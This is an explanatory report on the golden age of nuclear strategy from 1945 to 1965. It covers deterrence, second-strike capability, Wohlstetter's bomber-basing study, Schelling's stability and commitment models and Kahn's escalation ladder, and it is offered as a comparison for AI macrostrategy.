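# The golden age of nuclear strategy and its later stagnation as a comparison for AI macrostrategy

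## What was the golden age of nuclear strategy, and what would count as a plateau?

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states can use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them, for political ends without bringing on the war they fear. Between 1945 and about 1965, a small group of analysts developed most of the vocabulary governments still use to discuss it. Most were American civilians, and many worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War. Later writers called all or part of this period the field's golden age. The political scientist Stephen Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, considered the group's central question straightforward: how could a state use such weapons for political ends, given the risks of any nuclear exchange?

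### The basic terms

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more from it than they would gain. NATO, the Western alliance, hoped to keep the Soviet army out of West Germany by making plain that an invasion could end in nuclear war. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G, and thinks that retaliation causing a loss of C will follow with probability p. Attacking looks worse than holding back whenever p × C is larger than G. All three quantities are the attacker's estimates, so a government with thousands of warheads can still fail to deter if the other side doubts that it would use them or misreads what it means to protect.

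A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them, such as a Soviet missile attack on American bombers on their runways. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive such an attack to retaliate with devastating effect. The standard example is a missile submarine hidden at sea. Even if an attacker destroys every bomber, the submarines can still retaliate, so p × C stays large.

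Counterforce means targeting an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, for example by aiming at missile silos rather than cities. The usual purpose is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm one would suffer in a nuclear war, since missiles destroyed in their silos cannot be launched. Assured destruction is the ability to inflict a set level of damage on an enemy society even after absorbing a first strike. In the late 1960s the Pentagon put that level at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. When each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first, the result is mutual vulnerability, better known as mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

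Extended deterrence aims to prevent attacks on allies as well as on one's own territory. The United States promised to defend West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany, and backed the promise with nuclear weapons. Moscow had some reason to doubt that an American president would risk New York for Berlin, and that doubt prompted much of the theorising.

### The weapons and the field, 1945 to today

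Nuclear weapons changed quickly while the theorists worked, and each change altered the problem they were studying. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly. Thermonuclear (hydrogen) bombs could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so one could destroy a large city. Intercontinental missiles cut the warning of an attack from hours to about half an hour, and submarines let each side hide weapons for retaliation.

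| Period | Weapons | The field |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | The United States drops two atomic bombs on Japan (1945); the Soviet Union tests its own (1949) | Bernard Brodie edits *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the first major book on the subject |
| 1950–56 | The United States tests a thermonuclear device (1952); the Soviet Union follows by 1955 | Washington announces "massive retaliation", the threat to answer aggression with an overwhelming nuclear attack (1954); RAND studies the vulnerability of American bomber bases |
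| 1957–65 | The Soviet Union tests an intercontinental missile (1957); the first American missile submarine goes on patrol (1960) | Henry Kissinger and Robert Osgood write on limited war (1957), Albert Wohlstetter on vulnerable forces (1959), Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn on deterrence and nuclear war (1960) |
| 1966–75 | Missiles with several warheads enter service (1970) | Academic interest falls during the Vietnam War and the easing of US–Soviet tension |
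| 1976–91 | Both superpowers field more accurate missiles | The journal *International Security* begins (1976); money, students and archival research return |
| 1991–today | India and Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006) test weapons; China expands its arsenal | Attention moves to regional nuclear powers, then back to rivalry among the great powers |

By 1960 the bomber, the land-based long-range missile and the submarine-launched missile all existed, and they still carry today's strategic arsenals. Later decades brought better accuracy, more warheads per missile and more nuclear states, but arguably nothing that changed the problem as much as the developments of the fifteen years after Hiroshima. So if ideas slowed after 1965, the reason may simply be that theorists had fewer new weapons to think about.

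Writers disagree about how to divide the period since the golden age. Many call the years after the Cold War the "second nuclear age", a label that the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, credits to the strategist Colin Gray. NDU Press' *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) describes a first nuclear era that took shape in the 1960s and remained relevant through the 2010s, well past the end of the Cold War. In *Beyond Deterrence*, the historian Francis Gavin argues that there has only ever been one nuclear age.

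### Whose golden age?

Walt dated the golden age from 1955 to 1965. The political scientist David Baldwin (1995), in *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*, traced the label to Walt and to Gray, and objected that it left out the previous decade, 1945 to 1955, which he thought the most creative in the field's history. Scholars then asked what security was, how much prosperity or civil liberty a country should give up for it, and how far armaments could supply it. After 1955, he argued, they narrowed their focus to how to use a particular set of weapons. Baldwin still ranked deterrence theory among the most impressive achievements in the study of international relations, so his complaint was more about the field's narrowness than its quality. Avance, Cooley and colleagues (2023), in *United States Deterrence Policy*, a literature review for a Pentagon study, extend the golden age to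 1972, the year of the first US–Soviet agreements to limit strategic arms.

This report uses the dates 1945 to 1965 as a compromise. It starts early because Walt's decade excludes Brodie's 1946 book and RAND's report on bomber bases, which Classics of Strategy, an online guide to the literature, dates to 1954. An account of a burst of ideas about deterrence would be odd without them.

### Why anyone compares it with AI

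Macrostrategy is the study of which large-scale considerations should guide efforts to achieve good long-run outcomes. AI strategy is the part concerned with how states, companies and others should handle the development of advanced AI. People compare it with early nuclear strategy because in both cases a small group had to reason about a powerful new technology by deduction and analogy, before anyone had experienced the outcome they most feared. This lack of experience also made it easier for outsiders to enter nuclear strategy. Richard Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, recounts how Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon, retorted to a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had.

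Nuclear specialists have also begun to draw on this history. An article in the National Institute for Public Policy's Journal of Policy & Strategy (2026) applies the record of arms control to current proposals for AI arms control.

### Four things that can settle

Asking whether nuclear strategy was "settled" isn't very useful without specifying which part of it might have settled. A field has concepts, models, empirical claims and some degree of policy agreement, and any of these can change while the others stay the same.

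The inequality for deterrence shows how concepts, models, empirical claims and policies differ. Deterrence is a concept, and it has settled if people on opposite sides of an argument mean the same thing by the word. The formula p × C > G is a model that treats the attacker as a single, calculating decision-maker with a fair idea of the risks. It has settled if specialists agree on what follows from it and where it stops applying. It is an empirical claim that Soviet leaders in a given year thought p was high enough to hold back, and only evidence about those leaders could settle it. How many warheads to buy and where to aim them are policy questions. Two people who agree on everything else could still disagree about these because one cares more about protecting allies and the other cares more about avoiding an accidental war.

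Empirical questions in this field are unusually hard to settle. Gavin points out that when deterrence succeeds, nothing happens that anyone can observe. He finds it hard to imagine that nuclear weapons did not play the central part in the decline of great-power wars of conquest, but he concedes that this is hard to prove and that other scholars credit globalisation, changing norms or the rising cost of conventional war.

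American policy in 2026 is a good example of shared concepts and disputed policy. On 5 August Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, previewed a review of US nuclear strategy. NBC News reported the same day that the review would play down damage limitation, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). A congressional staffer told NBC that this did not match the president's position.

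Both sides of the dispute over damage limitation seem to understand what it is. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that wants smaller arsenals, wants the Pentagon to drop the requirement. Its *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) describes damage limitation as having enough forces to destroy most or all of an adversary's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. James Acton, in *Optimal Deterrence*, also wants to end the policy. He explains, much as its supporters would, that it is meant to make the United States' threat to risk nuclear war for an ally more believable by limiting the damage the country would suffer.

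The two camps even share some of the arithmetic. Pentagon estimates cited by Acton put China's operational warheads at a little over two hundred in 2020 and more than six hundred in 2024. If the United States is to target China's weapons, it needs more warheads as China's arsenal grows. Advocates of a build-up accept that conclusion. Franklin Miller, one of the architects of US nuclear strategy, holds that the United States must be able to threaten the key assets of Russia and China separately and together. Acton concludes from the same reasoning that the United States should stop targeting enemy nuclear forces. He argues that those forces are too hard to destroy for the policy to prevent much damage, and that Beijing and Moscow would answer a build-up with their own. The dispute is partly empirical (how many missiles would a strike destroy?) and partly about which risks to run, and very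 little of it is about concepts.

The pattern is also long-standing. Creedon, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trump's nuclear review* that every US administration since the atomic age began has reviewed the strategy it inherited. Gavin finds broad agreement among theorists that nobody can win a full-scale nuclear war once the other side has a secure second strike. Yet American leaders signed arms control treaties while buying counterforce weapons well beyond what that view required. He therefore wants historians to separate the history of nuclear thought from that of nuclear policy. The two diverged early. War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* contrasts Brodie, who argued in 1946 that the new weapons were too destructive to serve any policy goal, with President Eisenhower, who took the opposite view in 1955 during a crisis with China over offshore islands.

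On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Gavin argued that people often invoke "strategic stability" without clearly defining it. In its narrow sense, the phrase means that neither side gains by striking first. Some writers use it more broadly to mean that neither side gains by building more weapons, and a policy can easily satisfy only one of these definitions.

### What a plateau is

A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate at which a field produces new core ideas. A core idea is one that later writers have to use or argue against. Second-strike capability is a core idea, unlike a better estimate of the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The rate need not drop to zero. The National Institute for Public Policy credits Gray with essentially introducing, in a 1981 article, the study of strategic culture, which asks how a nation's history and habits shape its use of force. Strategic culture is arguably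 a core idea, but a field that produced one like it every decade would still be on a plateau compared with the 1950s. Deciding which ideas are core takes judgement, and hindsight skews that judgement because the ideas of 1959 have had more than sixty years to become unavoidable.

Convergence means that the members of a field come to agree, which is different from running short of new ideas. Walt wrote that by the mid-1960s the central questions were "well understood if not yet fully resolved". A field in that state could run short of new ideas while its members still disagreed. A stream of new ideas can also lead people to agree.

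A plateau also differs from a fall in attention or funding, and the 1980s are the best evidence that a field can plateau while both are growing. According to Walt, membership of the International Studies Association's security section rose from 316 to 683 between 1980 and 1990, and the MacArthur Foundation alone allocated $65 million to research on peace and security between 1984 and 1992. Baldwin thought the field that emerged from this boom was much like the one that had developed after 1955. Betts similarly wrote that ideas in the first cycle of Cold War work revolved around basic concepts such as deterrence, stability and credibility, and that the second cycle mostly elaborated them.

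Walt called those same years a renaissance, but he and Betts differ more in tone than in substance. Much of what Walt admired was better history, better data and more careful testing of theories, and Betts also thought the most novel work of the period was empirical. If that is right, new concepts stayed scarce through the 1980s while knowledge of how nuclear forces actually worked grew quickly. The years around 1970 are harder to interpret because academic interest and new ideas declined together, and having fewer people working on the subject would be enough to explain the lack of new ideas.

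## What did nuclear strategists work out between 1945 and 1965?

Most of the golden age's ideas were responses to problems with earlier ones. In 1946 Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces should now exist mainly to prevent war, by ensuring retaliation against an attacker. Over the next two decades other analysts asked when an enemy would believe such a threat, whether the forces behind it would survive long enough to carry it out, and how a government could use a threat that it would be mad to fulfil.

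### Averting war

Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, reasoned mostly from the destructive power of the bomb. He argued that ten bombs at most would destroy any city, so even a superb air defence would fail. He pointed out that on their best day in 1944 the British stopped 97 of 101 German flying bombs, but the other four would still have done enormous damage if they had been atomic. Some people replied that a defence is eventually found against every weapon. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) quoted Brodie's answer that after five centuries of firearms nobody had found an adequate defence against the bullet.

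If 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck a country, a government with 6,000 would have little advantage over an enemy with 2,000. Brodie concluded that the military had existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." Austin Long, in a 2008 history of deterrence research for RAND, credits him with setting the tone for what followed. Brodie thought the first step was to guarantee retaliation in kind, with forces that could keep fighting after the cities had been destroyed. He left the details to others, and the problem was not pressing while only the United States had the bomb.

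### The trouble with massive retaliation

Whether an enemy would believe a nuclear threat was a pressing question by January 1954, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced the policy of massive retaliation. Later that year William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, published an influential critique called *The Requirements of Deterrence*. The historian Benjamin Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, quotes Kaufmann's description of deterrence as "a special kind of forecast" about costs and risks. Kaufmann argued that the enemy makes this forecast, partly from what the United States has done before. The United States had fought in Korea without using atomic weapons, and it had not used them to save the French in Indochina. Moscow and Beijing therefore had little reason to expect it to destroy Soviet cities over the next small war, when it would risk losing American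 cities in return.

In the inequality p × C > G, massive retaliation makes C, the damage from retaliation, enormous. But it also lowers p, the chance of retaliation, because a government is less likely to carry out a more terrible threat over something minor. If C rises tenfold while p falls to a twentieth of its earlier value, p × C halves and the threat deters less. If the enemy acts anyway, Washington must either start a catastrophic war or back down. Schelling added that an enemy that decides to ignore a threat of all-out retaliation has every reason to open with an all-out attack, because a smaller attack would bring the same punishment.

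Kaufmann wanted the United States to be able to answer local attacks with local forces. In 1957 Robert Osgood and Henry Kissinger each turned this idea into a theory of limited war. Osgood, in *Limited War*, argued that a government should fight for specific political aims and use no more force than those aims require. He thought Americans found this hard because they were used to treating war as a crusade that ends in the enemy's surrender. Kissinger, in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, thought the United States could make up for the larger Soviet and Chinese armies by fighting limited wars with small nuclear weapons.

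The weak point in Kissinger's proposal was its assumption that a war could stay limited once both sides were using nuclear weapons. Schelling argued that limits hold when both sides can recognise them without negotiating. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, but "only small ones" leaves each side guessing where the other means to stop. By 1961 Kissinger had changed his mind and wanted to rely much more on conventional forces.

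### Where to keep the bombers

While Kaufmann was asking whether an enemy would believe the threat of retaliation, a team at RAND found that the bombers might not survive to carry it out. A later RAND report dates the start of this work to the summer of 1951, when the Air Force's headquarters staff sent RAND questions about the bomber force. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) asked which system of bases would give the bombers of 1956 to 1961 the most striking power.

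Distance made this hard. Most of the force would consist of about 1,600 B-47s, which could attack targets up to 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Even the nearest bases in the United States were about 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force had therefore planned to send the B-47s overseas as soon as a war began and operate them from bases there, which were closer to the targets but also closer to Soviet bombers.

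Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared four basing systems. They calculated how much it would cost to destroy the same Soviet industrial targets with each one while Soviet aircraft were attacking the bases.

| Where the bombers operate in wartime | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Overseas bases close to the Soviet Union | A small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the force on the ground |
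| Overseas bases further back | The worst showing: expensive to refuel and hardly any safer |
| The United States, refuelling in the air | Much safer, but more than three times as expensive as refuelling on the ground |
| The United States, refuelling briefly on the ground overseas | The cheapest, and the least affected by the size of the Soviet attack |

Bombers in the United States were in danger too. The team estimated that a surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers there, given the defences expected in 1956. Enough warning to fly the aircraft away would reduce losses to below 20 per cent, but bases overseas would rarely get that much warning.

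The team also tested spreading the bombers over more bases. This helped against a small Soviet stockpile, but the Soviet Union could cancel the benefit by building more bombs. Keeping the bombers off the base when the bombs fell worked better, because it depended much less on how many bombs the enemy had. The team therefore recommended that the bombers stay in the United States, inside the radar network, and leave their bases on warning. On their way to attack, they should land overseas only to refuel, for two or three hours at the bases nearest the enemy. Equipping a refuelling base added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. Relying on tanker aircraft alone to reach targets 5,200 nautical miles away multiplied the cost of the system by ten.

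The team listed several limits to the study. Most of its simulated campaigns targeted only Soviet industry, and overseas bases looked better for attacking an army on the move. The study's effect on policy is also hard to judge. Wohlstetter and colleagues noted that the Air Force was already moving towards the system they preferred, but by then RAND had been briefing officers on the results for some time.

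The study's more lasting contribution was to shift strategists' attention from the number of bombers on each side to the number that would survive an attack. Schelling pointed out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

The team's remedy would not last. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded in a follow-up paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, that the bomber defences planned for the 1950s would be useless against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with almost no warning.

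### Why deterrence is not automatic

By the late 1950s many writers believed that two nuclear powers would deter each other more or less automatically. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared them to two scorpions in a bottle. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1959) argued that this belief was dangerously wrong, and named Winston Churchill, George Kennan and Kissinger among those who held it. He thought they had confused the ability to strike first with the ability to strike back after being attacked, and that only the second deters a surprise attack.

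Wohlstetter took one of his examples from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if each bomber had its own site and an extremely strong shelter, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by the ten thousand missiles.

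A retaliatory force has to meet six requirements, and surviving an attack is only one of them. It must operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered. If a force lost a fifth of its remaining weapons at each of the last five steps, only about a third of its weapons would destroy their targets.

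Solving one problem often made another worse. Submarines were good at surviving an attack but hard to communicate with. A missile small enough to move or hide could carry fewer decoys to get it past the defences. Spreading bombers out was expensive, since a squadron of heavy bombers cost about $500 million over five years and a single missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy it. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's advantage at about ten to one.

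Wohlstetter thought a sane government with such an advantage might start a nuclear war if it expected something worse from waiting. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. Its leaders might see a successful first strike as the smaller risk if a revolt were spreading through Eastern Europe or they saw signs of an American attack.

This was the most speculative part of his case, and it relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. He expected the Soviet Union to become able to launch a vastly larger attack with little warning, and feared that at some point in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter it. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The part of the article that lasted, the distinction between striking first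 and striking second, did not depend on the forecast.

Wohlstetter also criticised the American plan to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. The missiles would be so exposed that few would survive a Soviet attack, which made them nearly useless for retaliation. They could still be used to strike first, so Soviet leaders might reasonably wonder whether that was their purpose.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

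Getting bombers off the ground quickly created a new danger, because a false alarm could provoke a Soviet attack. In the basing study, Wohlstetter and colleagues had proposed an automatic alarm sensitive enough to send the bombers up two or three times a year, even if no attack was coming. By October 1957, Wilson recounts, the Air Force was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. Under a procedure called "fail-safe", bombers that took off on a warning would turn back unless they received a further order. But the Soviet Union might see them coming and attack before they turned back.

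Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed this danger with the example of a homeowner who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar just left. Each may shoot anyway, because he fears that the other is about to and knows that the other has the same fear about him.

A calculation shows when fear of this kind is enough to start a war. Suppose Soviet leaders count peace as a loss of 0, striking first as a loss of 20 and being struck first as a loss of 100. Let p be the chance they give to an imminent American attack. Their expected loss is then 100p if they wait and 20 if they strike, so striking first is the better choice for them when p is above 20 per cent.

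If the United States moved its weapons to submarines, a Soviet first strike would bring devastating retaliation, and the Soviet loss from striking first would rise from 20 to 90. The threshold would rise to 90 per cent, so Soviet leaders would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming before it made sense to strike. A false alarm caused by a flock of geese on a radar screen would not make them that certain.

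Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). If peace has a payoff of 0, the critical risk is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

The example makes strong assumptions: each government acts as one person who tries to minimise expected cost, can put all these outcomes on a single scale, and can only attack now or wait. It also assumes that striking first costs 20 whatever the other side was about to do. If striking costs 60 when both sides attack at once, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The threshold falls if peace also has a cost. For example, if a revolt in Eastern Europe makes peace cost 10, the threshold falls from 20 to 11 per cent, which illustrates Wohlstetter's argument about desperate governments.

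Ellsberg used the idea of critical risk to show why more weapons could make a country less safe. The American Thor and Jupiter missiles would hardly increase Soviet losses if the Soviet Union struck first, since the strike would destroy most of them, but they would greatly increase Soviet losses if the United States struck first. Suppose they raise Soviet losses from 20 to 21 in the first case and from 100 to 150 in the second. The critical risk then falls from 20 to 14 per cent, which makes a Soviet attack more likely.

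So far the chance of attack has been a fixed number, but Schelling wanted to know whether it could keep rising as each side reacted to the other's fear. To his surprise, this did not happen in his first model, which gave each side a small, known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. Suppose that chance is 15 per cent for both sides, and a side should strike first only if the other's chance is above 20 per cent. Neither has reason to strike, and both know it, so considering each other's fears changes nothing. If one side's chance is instead 25 per cent, the other should strike at once. Both can see this, so both attack without any gradual build-up of fear.

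Schelling found his spiral when he let each side adjust its warning system. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and start a war by accident. Suppose that whenever one side's chance of attacking by mistake rises by 1 percentage point, the other side makes its warning system more sensitive, and its own chance rises by half a point. The first side's chance then rises by another quarter of a point, and so on. The steps shrink, and the first side's chance ends up about 1.33 points higher than it started. In general, if the two sides' responses to a one-point rise are a and b, the original rise is multiplied by 1/(1 − ab), as long as ab is below 1. If each side instead responds to a one-point rise with 1.2 points, every step is larger than the last and the chance of war keeps climbing.

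Schelling called the balance stable when disturbances die out in this way. Wilson traces the calculation to the models of national income that Schelling had built in the 1940s as a follower of the economist John Maynard Keynes. Historians have usually assumed instead that strategic stability followed from the logic of deterrence, or from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. On Wilson's account, Wohlstetter and others later used "stability" to justify policies they already favoured. The dates support him, since Wohlstetter was recommending protected bombers well before Schelling's paper. This suggests that strategists agreed on the policy first and found the theory afterwards, though it does not weaken the argument for protecting bombers.

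This reasoning led to uncomfortable conclusions. A weapon that can only kill civilians gives its owner no reason to strike first, so Schelling considered it defensive. Weapons accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles are the provocative ones. Large arsenals could also be safer than small ones. Suppose each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the attacker wants to leave the victim with fewer than 100 missiles. The attacker needs a little over 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin built a theory of arms control around stability, which they considered more important than reducing the number of weapons.

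### Making threats believable

A secure second strike does much less to deter attacks on allies (extended deterrence), because retaliating for an attack on West Berlin would still be suicidal. In his 1959 paper *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, the Princeton political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter an attack. A defender can threaten to harm the attacker in return (punishment) or make the attack unlikely to succeed (denial).

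Suppose West Germany would be worth 100 to Moscow and nuclear retaliation would do 1,000 in damage to the Soviet Union. If an invasion has a 90 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 90, so the threat deters Soviet leaders only if they believe the chance of retaliation is above 9 per cent. If NATO adds enough troops to cut the chance of success to 40 per cent, a chance of retaliation above 4 per cent is enough. Denial is also easier to believe, since troops under attack will probably fight back whatever their government has threatened, but the extra troops are expensive.

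Schelling looked for ways to make the threat of punishment believable without matching the Soviet army. One was commitment, which he discussed in a 1956 essay on bargaining. Someone can gain an advantage by giving up the option of backing down, as long as the other side knows they have done so. An army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy must either fight or stay away. American troops in Europe worked in a similar way. There were too few to stop a Soviet invasion, but Schelling explained that their purpose was to convince Moscow that the United States could not stay out of a European war even if it wanted to.

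A commitment can more easily stop someone from acting than make them act. If one driver parks across a road, the next driver has to decide whether to crash. To make the parked driver move, the second driver would have to drive at him and be unable to stop. Schelling called threats of this second kind "compellent", and later coined "compellence" for using threats or limited harm to make an opponent act or stop acting. He thought compellence usually required harm that began immediately and continued until the opponent gave in.

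That creates a problem when the harm is nuclear war. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll drown us both." If he starts rocking the boat, his threat becomes much more believable, because the boat may tip over whether he wants it to or not.

Here is how that might work in Berlin. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in an all-out war, while Washington would lose 50 if West Berlin fell and Moscow would gain 15 by taking it. A threat of certain war is not believable, because Washington would lose 1,000 to avoid losing 50. But suppose Washington sends an armoured column towards the city, creating a 2 per cent risk of all-out war. The expected loss to each side is 20. Washington would accept that to avoid losing 50, but Moscow would not accept it to gain 15.

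The risk has to be real, so Schelling needed to explain how a government could fail to control its own decision to go to war. He thought the ordinary flaws of government were enough to explain it. In a crisis, officials act on incomplete evidence and pass some decisions to subordinates, and the outcome may depend on who happens to be in the room. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, where nobody knows exactly when they will slip. A crisis may have carried a serious risk of war even if it ended peacefully.

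The Berlin example works only because Washington has more at stake. If the city were also worth 50 to Moscow, a 2 per cent risk would not make either side back down, and each might raise the risk hoping the other would do so first. Schelling accepted that the tactic could become a war of nerves and that the Soviet Union could use it too. So he had explained how a threat of nuclear war could be believable, but had not shown that the side defending the status quo would usually win.

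### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wanted governments to think about what they would do if deterrence failed. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he compared possible wars that would kill from 2 million to 160 million Americans, and argued that the difference was worth planning for. He also divided deterrence into three types. Type I deters a direct attack on the United States. Type II deters extreme provocations, such as an invasion of Western Europe, by threatening an American first strike. Type III deters smaller provocations with smaller penalties.

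Type II requires the United States to be able to strike first and survive the retaliation, so Kahn wanted civil defence and weapons that could destroy Soviet forces. Ellsberg objected to the policy, and his own framework shows one of the dangers. In the earlier case, Soviet leaders lose 90 if they strike first and 100 if they are struck first. If better American weapons raise the loss from being struck first to 300, the critical risk falls from 90 to 30 per cent. Kahn's policy might therefore make an invasion of Europe less likely but a panicked Soviet attack more likely. Which danger is greater depends on facts about Soviet leaders that neither man could observe.

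In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war", in which both sides fire everything they have. He put the main threshold for using nuclear weapons after rung 20, so more than half of the rungs lie above it. Most people would have regarded crossing that threshold as the end of the world, but Kahn wanted to show that governments would still have choices. He also wanted to show that a side with a clear advantage on some rungs could press an opponent who was afraid to climb higher, which he called escalation dominance.

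Kahn described escalation as a ladder and Schelling described it as a slippery slope, which led to different advice. On Kahn's ladder, leaders choose each step, so it helps to have better forces than the enemy at every level. Schelling's leaders may lose control, so having better forces at one level matters less than being willing to run a shared risk. Kahn knew that the ladder was a metaphor and that two governments might not agree on what the steps were. If Moscow regarded any nuclear explosion on its territory as the start of all-out war, many of his distinctions would disappear in an actual war.

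### How quickly the ideas came

In 1960 Schelling complained that the theory of deterrence had developed slowly, that its concepts were still vague, and that it had nothing comparable to the scientific literature on smog. In retrospect, though, the pace looks very fast, since eleven of the thirteen entries below appeared in the eight years from 1954 to 1961. The dates are publication dates, and the list leaves out ideas that did not last, which makes the period look tidier than it was.

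| Year | Idea | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The main purpose of armed forces is to avert war | Brodie |
| 1954 | A threat must be believable as well as terrible | Kaufmann |
| 1954 | What matters is how many bombers survive an attack | Wohlstetter and colleagues |
| 1956 | Giving up one's own options can strengthen a threat | Schelling |
| 1957 | War can have limited aims and limited means | Kissinger, Osgood |
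| 1958 | Fear of surprise attack can cause one; a stable balance dampens the fear | Schelling |
| 1959 | Deterrence requires the ability to strike second and is not automatic | Wohlstetter |
| 1959 | Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment | Snyder |
| 1960 | A shared risk of war can be a believable threat | Schelling |
| 1960 | Each side has a critical risk above which it prefers to strike | Ellsberg |
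| 1960 | Deterring an attack on oneself differs from deterring other provocations | Kahn |
| 1961 | Arms control should aim at stability | Schelling and Halperin |
| 1965 | Conflict can escalate through many distinct steps | Kahn |

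## Was deterrence theory settled by the mid-1960s?

Nearly all of the field's vocabulary was in print by 1966, and strategists were still using it twenty years later. When Congress debated the MX missile in the early 1980s, members asked whether its silos would survive a Soviet first strike, and whether its accurate warheads might tempt Moscow to fire early. Wohlstetter and Schelling had raised both questions by 1960. The concepts lasted, but it is less clear that anyone had solved the problems they described.

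### The case that it was

Lawrence Freedman, whose *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* is the standard history of the subject, dates most of the important conceptual work on deterrence to the 1950s and 1960s. Towards the end of the Cold War, he thought strategists had moved on to second- and third-order issues. He suggested that strategic thought might have reached a dead end if all they could do in future was rearrange old concepts for each new weapon or round of arms control. *Casting the atomic canon* (Egeland, Fraise and Taha, 2021), a review of the book's four editions, quotes his 1989 remark about "the intellectual exhaustion of nuclear strategy".

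The two cycles of research that Betts described fit this account, since the first produced basic concepts and the second produced variations on them. He added that by the 1960s theorists had highly developed ideas about how to arrange nuclear forces so that neither superpower would attack, and that these ideas profoundly influenced civilian leaders. In a later article, he wrote that the purpose, logic and effectiveness of deterrence "were well understood" during the Cold War.

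Freedman's argument is better evidence that deterrence theory had reached a plateau than that it was settled. He thought strategists had run out of ideas without solving their main problem, which was how to use nuclear weapons for a worthwhile political purpose. Peace seemed to depend on the danger that leaders would act irrationally or that events would get out of hand. He considered this close to the opposite of strategy, since a strategist is supposed to control events. He later softened this judgement, and by 2003 he thought it had been a mistake to call the practice non-strategic. Egeland and colleagues say it is unclear why he changed his mind.

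### Schelling's two aims

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1989 that a "basic tension" ran through the work of all the leading strategists. They accepted that all-out war had become absurd once both superpowers had thermonuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Yet they also wanted, often at the same time, to use the threat of nuclear war for purposes well beyond deterring a nuclear attack.

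*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026) traces this tension through Schelling's books. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Halperin wanted both superpowers to accept their vulnerability and cooperate to avoid a war that neither wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained how a government could exploit the danger of such a war to make its opponent back down.

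In the summer of 1961 Schelling applied the second idea to a real crisis. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been threatening the Western position in West Berlin since 1958, and President Kennedy was about to address the country on the possibility of military action. Kennedy's weekend reading for 21 July included Schelling's paper "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that it had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy.

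The problem was what to do if Soviet and East German forces blocked the road to Berlin and destroyed an American division sent to open it. Schelling thought Moscow would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear attack. He also saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win the local battle, because the fighting would either pause or turn into general war. He advised Kennedy to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", and to choose targets for the message Washington would send Soviet leaders by striking them. He thought the difference between using one weapon and a hundred would lie mainly in how much risk each side perceived. On Gavin's reading, this meant being ready to explode a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory as a demonstration, presumably once the conventional battle was going badly. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might reply with selective strikes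 of its own.

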